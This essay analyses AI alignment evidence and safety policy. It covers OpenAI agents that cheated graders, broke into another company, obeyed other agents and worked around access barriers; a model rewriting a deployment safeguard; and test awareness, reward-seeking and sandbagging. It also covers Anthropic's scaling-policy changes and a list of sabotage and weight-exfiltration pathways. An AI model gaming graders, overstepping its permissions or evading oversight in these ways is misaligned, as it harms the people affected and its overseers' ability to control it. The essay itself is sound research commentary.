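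The way reinforcement learning compares attempts helps explain how this happens. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training pushes it towards those that scored above the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the rate at which the average reward rises as κησ, where σ is the spread of scores within a group and κη is a constant for the training set-up. If every attempt at an impossible task fails without cheating, the spread is zero and the model learns nothing. If one attempt cheats and fools the grader, it is the only one above average, and training pushes the model towards cheating.

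Even a rare behaviour can become common in this way. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and each round of training raises the odds of cheating by 5%. After 100 rounds it would cheat in 57% of attempts. If it had started at 0.01%, it would cheat in only 1.3%, which is a good reason to work on alignment before reinforcement learning begins. But even with that lower starting rate, it would cheat in 63% of attempts after 200 rounds. Early alignment work delays the problem, so developers still have to fix the grading that rewards cheating.

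Real training is messier than this, but the approach has some support. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes predicting how training would change a behaviour from how common it was beforehand and how much reward it earned. The predictions held up well across 318 runs, with the constant fitted to just one of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also uses a simple model to study how alignment before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, and describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that real language models trained in four deliberately flawed environments often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

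Unauthorised communication between agents also rose during the run. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work in teams. It usually began when agents came across a note that another agent had written as a memory aid for itself.

The agents also rarely gave up, even on the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned longer. The agents were too willing to take orders from each other. One recognised that it should not attack a real company and paused, but another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation.

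OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to the break-in, and the evidence supports little more. It shows that the behaviour rose in training and then appeared in a test, but not how the model would have behaved without that training. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account, but it is plausible. Anthropic has this problem too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly blames incidents with its models on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

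### Rewarding a safe stop

OpenAI's main change has been wider use of graders that assess how a model approached a task as well as whether it completed it. These graders reward the model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely.

Suppose a model earns one point for passing a task and zero otherwise, and cheating on an impossible task fools the grader one time in twenty. Cheating then earns 0.05 points on average, and stopping earns none. If stopping safely earned half a point, cheating would score higher on average only if it fooled the grader more than half the time.

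It is hard to know which tasks are impossible. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem honestly, the same half point for stopping would teach it to quit. A grader should therefore reward stopping only when the task is broken, but a task that no model has solved may just be hard. When OpenAI later gave Astra some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, Astra solved them legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

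OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original task and permissions even if they find an exposed password or another agent tries to persuade them otherwise. On 26 August, eight days before it released Astra, OpenAI said this work was still under way. It said many of the advances were already going into its next generation of models, but did not say which had reached Astra.

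### Astra's alignment tests

The most relevant test uses the same kind of task that led to the break-in. For a set of extremely hard ExploitGym problems, OpenAI planted a second copy of each answer in surrounding infrastructure that was off-limits to the model. Getting to the copy took about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. OpenAI ran this honeypot test without the safeguards that customers' models have. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in about 56% of attempts, and Astra never did.

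OpenAI wrote the test after the incident and says it did not build honeypots into Astra's training to prepare for the test. Training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the effect of that training carried over to a new situation.

The table shows the honeypot result alongside several other tests from the system card.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
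|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking infrastructure outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked action | Retrying or bypassing an action that a reviewing model had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace software | Causing harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
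| Workplace software, with rules on when to ask the user | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row, but its 19% in the warnings row is still high. OpenAI points out that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of these workarounds. Both points are reasonable, but the July agents also started by working around ordinary restrictions.

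Tests built to provoke bad behaviour are a poor guide to how often it happens in normal work. OpenAI therefore took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It cut each conversation off at a certain point, had Sol and Astra each continue from there, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

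Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received a level 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that prevented staff from deploying unreviewed code. Flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol, but most other kinds were less common.

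A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about 0.06%, which would mean about 630 serious flags over a million similar tasks. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so halving the number of incidents does not necessarily halve the risk.

The outside review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* is much harsher, calling it "bullshit" to make qualitative claims about alignment from numbers on mundane tasks. That criticism is too strong for the comparison between the two models, because both faced the same tasks and Astra clearly did better. But the review is right to object to the broader claim that Astra is well aligned, because a model could behave well on tens of thousands of routine coding tasks and still do something terrible in an unusual situation. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish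 reliability in other settings.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these results rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. OpenAI wrote in an earlier alignment post that models' awareness of being tested had influenced alignment evaluation results.

In the simulated Codex tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had written down this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring up to a point, but the models may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes. OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation and asking it to pick the real one. The model picked Astra's simulated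 continuation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

Apollo Research saw a much higher rate of suspicion. In about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra said it was being evaluated. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's suspicion and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

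A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. AISI found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated hacking challenges, and that it often considered whether the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the attacks would be less worrying. AISI was still studying this, but noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. Astra also frequently asked the user for permission in these tests, and in 27% of cases it went ahead after only automated replies.

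### How far alignment training carries over

No company can train a model on every situation it will face, so alignment training has to generalise. The most detailed public evidence that it can is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, mostly on older Claude models. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

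They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations almost identical to those in the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked best. They matched the best results from the test-like training with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader alignment assessment.

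Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude had learned to behave well in chats, but when it had tools and a dramatic scenario, it reverted to what it had learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about bad AIs. To test this, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This gives some idea of what OpenAI might gain by changing its pre-training data, although Anthropic added its documents after the main pre-training.

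The improvement also persisted through reinforcement learning, but the team tested this on tasks meant to make the model harmless. The July models' training rewarded some of their cheating, which is a much tougher test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure whether models do what they think their grader wants, even when users or developers want something else. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy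 used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the leaders would have a negative gap.

They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. It also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early checkpoint much less.

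This is a serious problem for the safe-stop graders. A reward-seeking model may learn only that graders now reward stopping, and keep cheating where it predicts that it isn't being graded. It would still do well on alignment tests, so a good score at the end of training can't distinguish it from an aligned model. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

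It is unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

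Researchers have begun to study which kinds of training make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training does, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, including those where a trick learned on another kind of task fails. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It makes a similar prediction about training that is more varied but uses the same amount of computing power.

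This can be true even though *Teaching Claude Why* found that more varied safety training helped. Varied training favours whatever behaviour earns reward across all the tasks, so variety should help when that behaviour is good and hurt when it is pleasing a flawed grader.

Anthropic has become more cautious since May. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team, which studies what happens inside models, has shifted from trying to understand them completely to catching misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes. Such methods could give a blocking evaluation like OpenAI's evidence that does not depend on what a model does or writes when it detects signs of a test.

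## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, while OpenAI's framework has kept the same text since April 2025. Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to hold back any model it could not make safe enough. It now promises to publish its assessment of the danger, and it must delay a model only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

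### The original promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public promise not to train or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, turned this promise into rules that staff could apply. The term at first covered both models and protections, but from October 2024 it meant only the protections, some against misuse of a model and some against theft of its weights.

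ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. It included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing. ASL-4 would have had to protect them from states too, but Anthropic left it largely undefined and hoped to fill in the details as models improved.

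Capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. A model needed full ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, it needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. Two higher thresholds, substantial help for a state's weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, pointed to ASL-4.

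From October 2024, Anthropic also had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold, so an ambiguous test result led to stronger safeguards.

The promise always had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from 2024, it applied if any other developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic could lower its requirements and would press the US government to act. The 2024 exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be binding.

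### How the levels worked in practice

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported some small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to include the required safety buffer. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and concluded it needed more flexibility. The next version of the policy doubled the interval between tests to six months and removed the fixed buffer.

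The policy faced a much bigger test in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough argument that its models would not help a novice with chemical or biological weapons. It added classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and limited how fast data could leave its network to slow down anyone copying the weights. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal made it harder for them to put it off.

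In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mostly from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change in the month it first had to meet the standard, and Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

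By February 2026, Anthropic's models were close to the next threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not have this ability, but said that the ability was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

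### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table summarises both for each threshold, as of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
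|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and brief policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
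| The model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not do this |
| The model fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top research teams | Complete a list of projects on security, internal monitoring, alignment assessment and red-teaming | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, the company's own staff up to the chief executive, and the model itself |

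The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it expects to do itself widens as the danger grows. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety. If a model dramatically accelerated AI progress, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to protect the model's weights against states, but the current policy only recommends this.

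Anthropic has removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list. It has also removed cyberattacks, which it had been studying as a possible threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, and suggest it may have decided that these risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. OpenAI, by contrast, first used its Critical rating for cyberattack ability.

### Reports, reviewers and vetoes

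Two new kinds of document replace much of the old system. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, most with target dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and can change them, but it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how large the risks from its models are and whether the benefits justify them. The report also covers some models that only staff use.

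Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that matters to the overall assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors, can also request a public or private review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have approved the report, and a bad review would embarrass the company but not block anything.

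Under the governance rules, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The policy gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust one real veto. Anthropic might conclude that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but still want to go ahead because its own models add little to that risk. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both bodies must approve the Risk Report. The policy does not set a level of risk at which they should refuse.

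### When Anthropic has to delay

The only rules that require a delay because of risk are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

One rule applies if Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

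The other applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay until it does.

A third rule requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, but does not require a delay.

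Suppose four competitors are close to building highly capable models, and each independently has a 70% chance of making a convincing safety argument. The chance that all four do is only 24%. In the other 76% of cases, at least one competitor fails to make a convincing argument and neither delay rule applies, even though a race would be most dangerous in those cases. Anthropic may not know which situation it is in, because companies keep much of their work secret. If evidence is missing, neither rule applies, whereas under the old policy, missing evidence about a model led to stronger protections.

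Karnofsky defends this choice, arguing that a rule forcing Anthropic to pause whenever it lacked proof that its competitors were being cautious could greatly disadvantage the company without helping anyone. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks both its benefits and drawbacks are "pretty low".

The appendix never requires a delay because of biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not maintain them. Anthropic has already had a serious lapse in keeping this promise. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a gap that lasted 11 months.

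The appendix now also matters in the near term. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the automated-research threshold. If such a model is imminent, the delay rules depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

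| Version | Changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | A clearer automated-research threshold, based on a doubling of AI progress and not of researchers' productivity; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix does not require it; changes to how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 (29 April) | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers, plus regular briefings |
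| 3.3 (26 May) | A new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; revised rules on publishing extra risk analyses of individual models |
| 3.4 (8 July) | A further change to the automated-research threshold; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; a cut-off date for each report's contents up to 30 days before publication; disclosure of every redaction; permission to split a report between several reviewers |

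Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the trust order a review on its own initiative, which it could not do before. The change to who sees unredacted reports weakens oversight, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important, and fewer of them are now certain to see everything. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share with everyone at a growing company, and it still gives other staff a version with few redactions.

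The new biological threshold is harder to classify because it raises the required level of skill but lowers the required level of harm. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. From version 3.3, the model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The Roadmap still used the old wording in October.

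In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Version 3.4 remained the current policy, even though Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had met the research threshold.

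### How Anthropic graded one of its goals

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a goal for testing the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. It wanted to be able to find jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic would judge the result in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

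Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions used in recent bounties. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

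This looks like real progress, because Anthropic can now search for weaknesses in a new classifier before many attackers have had time to try, and the best human entry is a demanding comparison. But Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the test, ran the contests and declared success. Its announcement gives no details of how the company scored entries, though Anthropic promised a fuller account later. The reported contests involved only biological weapons, while the goal also covered chemical ones. Beating the best entry on each question also doesn't mean the system beat everyone's findings combined, since participants may have found many different jailbreaks that it missed.

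Other goals went less smoothly. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security by four and a half months to work on more ordinary improvements. In October it considered the project broadly complete, although it had put little work into the planned physical security controls. Anthropic succeeded more clearly in a related project, building a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This would help expose an attacker who had secretly modified the model.

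The alignment goal was due on 1 October. It included checks that Claude's training matched its constitution, and thorough attempts to find flaws in Anthropic's evidence that its models were aligned. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal. It had published its assessments and kept the constitution up to date, but had tested its evidence less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of a sample of training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic's October Roadmap (2026) does not replace the goal, and promises only to keep the public constitution current while the company thinks about better goals.

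Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and readers can compare the old goals with the results, which is more than most companies offer. But when it partly missed a goal on one of the Roadmap's four subjects, no delay or outside decision followed, because the policy does not require either.

### Why Anthropic gave up the stopping rule

Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot remove the danger to the world by stopping, because that danger depends on every developer. If careful companies pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The careful companies also lose the advanced models they need for safety research and some of their influence over what happens next.

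The argument might be weaker if a pause would persuade others to act, but Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. In biology, for example, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after it activated ASL-3, despite a well-funded randomised trial. A company that shut down on such evidence would probably look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. Karnofsky also thinks a company near the front of a race is better placed to propose that everyone slow down.

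The next set of requirements was also much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the company from attacks by states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so heavily that it had a similar effect. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that the highest of its five security levels was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

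Karnofsky argues that the stopping rule was making Anthropic's risk assessments worse. If finding that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company, everyone involved had a reason not to find it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. He argues that staff can describe the danger more honestly when doing so does not carry such a severe penalty.

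Karnofsky also thinks the policy worked because missing a public goal was embarrassing, rather than because of the threat of stopping, and that this pressure works best when people can reach the goal. He worries that the old goals' focus on preventing the theft of model weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

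He considered keeping the old rule until Anthropic had to use the rule's exception. But he expected that nobody would react when it did, and that other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and preferred to explain it openly, before a crisis.

### Whether reporting is a good replacement

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then invoke the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because invoking the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its models added. They also value the reports on internal models, and stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

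They still think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its public commitment to pause. Breaking that commitment would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators, while a report that admits to high risk and defends the release would get a milder reaction. They argue that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain ability. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should also be pushing harder for regulation.

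They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger criticism in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A promise to stop matters only when the company would otherwise continue. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Karnofsky. Anthropic's leaders thought they might soon reach thresholds that would force a long pause, and the company removed the rule before reaching them. The old policy's exception was meant for cases where competitors passed a threshold without equivalent protections.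 Anthropic never invoked it, and acknowledged in version 3.0 that the race it feared, in which careful developers paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen".

Karnofsky answers part of this objection. Changing the rule openly was better than breaking it quietly, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But people who joined or supported the company because of the promise could not have known that Anthropic would drop it before it was tested, and they now have less reason to trust the next one.

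Staff felt pressure that could distort their assessments because they believed the rule might really stop the company, so the rule had some force. Anthropic could have relieved that pressure by letting someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it recommends a similar system for the whole industry. Karnofsky explains that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become donors to them. This is a good reason to introduce external review slowly, but a weaker reason to remove the consequence that a reviewer could have enforced.

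The remaining commitments depend heavily on the people in charge. Mowshowitz thinks the most important are the regular reports, the Roadmap, and the points where senior leaders, the board or the trust can veto a major advance. Beyond these, he sees little that would bind Anthropic except its own concern for safety.

That concern can still lead to a pause. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has a section on the company's "voluntary actions". The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it to. If the pause was voluntary, though, Anthropic can end it at any time.

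## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and its outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy has required regular Risk Reports since February 2026. In the 186-page report it published on 14 August, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

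The estimate covers two models as of 15 July. One is Claude Mythos 5, which was Anthropic's strongest released model. The other, which Anthropic calls only "Model 2", was slightly more capable overall but weaker in some areas. Anthropic had no plans to release it. The report does not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date. Anthropic also assessed the risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons, but less formally.

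### A level of risk instead of a pass mark

A model either meets a capability threshold or doesn't, and meeting it triggers a consequence. When OpenAI rates a model Critical, for example, it has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A Risk Report instead gives an estimate of risk and the reasons for it. No rating automatically stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model, so Anthropic didn't have to take any action when the rating changed from "very low" to "low".

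The advantage of a risk estimate is that it can change before any threshold is crossed. In an April update on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. A yes-or-no test might have given the same answer in February, April and August.

The disadvantage of using words for the ratings is that one reader may take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 50. Anthropic could satisfy both without either noticing that they disagree.

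In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the August change to increased uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had become less sure of its reasons for thinking its models were safe, but had not necessarily found that they were worse than it had thought.

### Eight pathways to catastrophe

Anthropic is concerned that a model could use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen.

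A model could hold back effort across a lot of safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy its weights to outside computers and run there, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other large AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

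Anthropic argues that the list is good enough because it thought carefully about how misalignment would play out and these are the pathways it found. This argument is weak because a team that had missed a ninth pathway would be just as confident. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company to fool a scorer that did not exist, which few people would have predicted.

Anthropic separately assesses deliberate misalignment, in which a person or another model plants dangerous goals in a model. It rates this risk low because a capable backdoor would be hard to insert without detection, and because few people would want to cause a catastrophe that could also hurt them. The first reason seems stronger, because someone who doesn't want a catastrophe might still plant a backdoor to gain secret control of a model and misjudge the danger.

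### The argument for "low"

Anthropic considers three kinds of accidental misalignment. The first is misalignment it has already seen in its models. The other two are severe misalignment it doesn't know about, which could affect a model's behaviour almost everywhere (pervasive) or only in particular situations (context-dependent). The total risk from each kind depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether Anthropic would stop it in time.

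| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Anthropic uses this term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control them. If a model can't do that, a long search that finds no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

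As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance, before any checks, that a model has severe hidden misalignment. If the checks would detect it nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model is so good at hiding it that the checks would detect it only two times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 4%.

Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Astra is not an Anthropic model, but Anthropic's models are improving too, so this is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's claim will hold for long.

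Anthropic's evidence on known misalignment is its record of how its models have behaved. It finds some of this behavior worrying but none of it catastrophic. It thinks the models were trying too hard to succeed at their tasks, and it has seen no sign of hidden aims. It admits that a model that quietly holds back effort is inherently hard to catch, and that when the report came out, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at AISI.

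**Severe, pervasive misalignment.** Anthropic calls this very unlikely for four reasons:

- Earlier, weaker models went through similar training, and the company never saw the problem in them.
- Researchers have produced pervasively misaligned models on purpose, but the bad behaviour was not subtle, and Anthropic does not expect ordinary training to produce anything on that scale.
- It would be strange for a model to start behaving this way in use without any sign of it in training.
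- Anthropic believes its alignment tests work even on models that suspect a test, and that it has not trained its models to do well on those tests alone.

The first reason depends on new models resembling old ones. If abilities or motives change suddenly as models grow, Anthropic can infer little about the next model from the clean record of weaker ones, and it could at the same time lose the protection of models' limited ability to act covertly. Anthropic became less confident in the second reason after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened even though nobody had set out to train a model to attack other companies.

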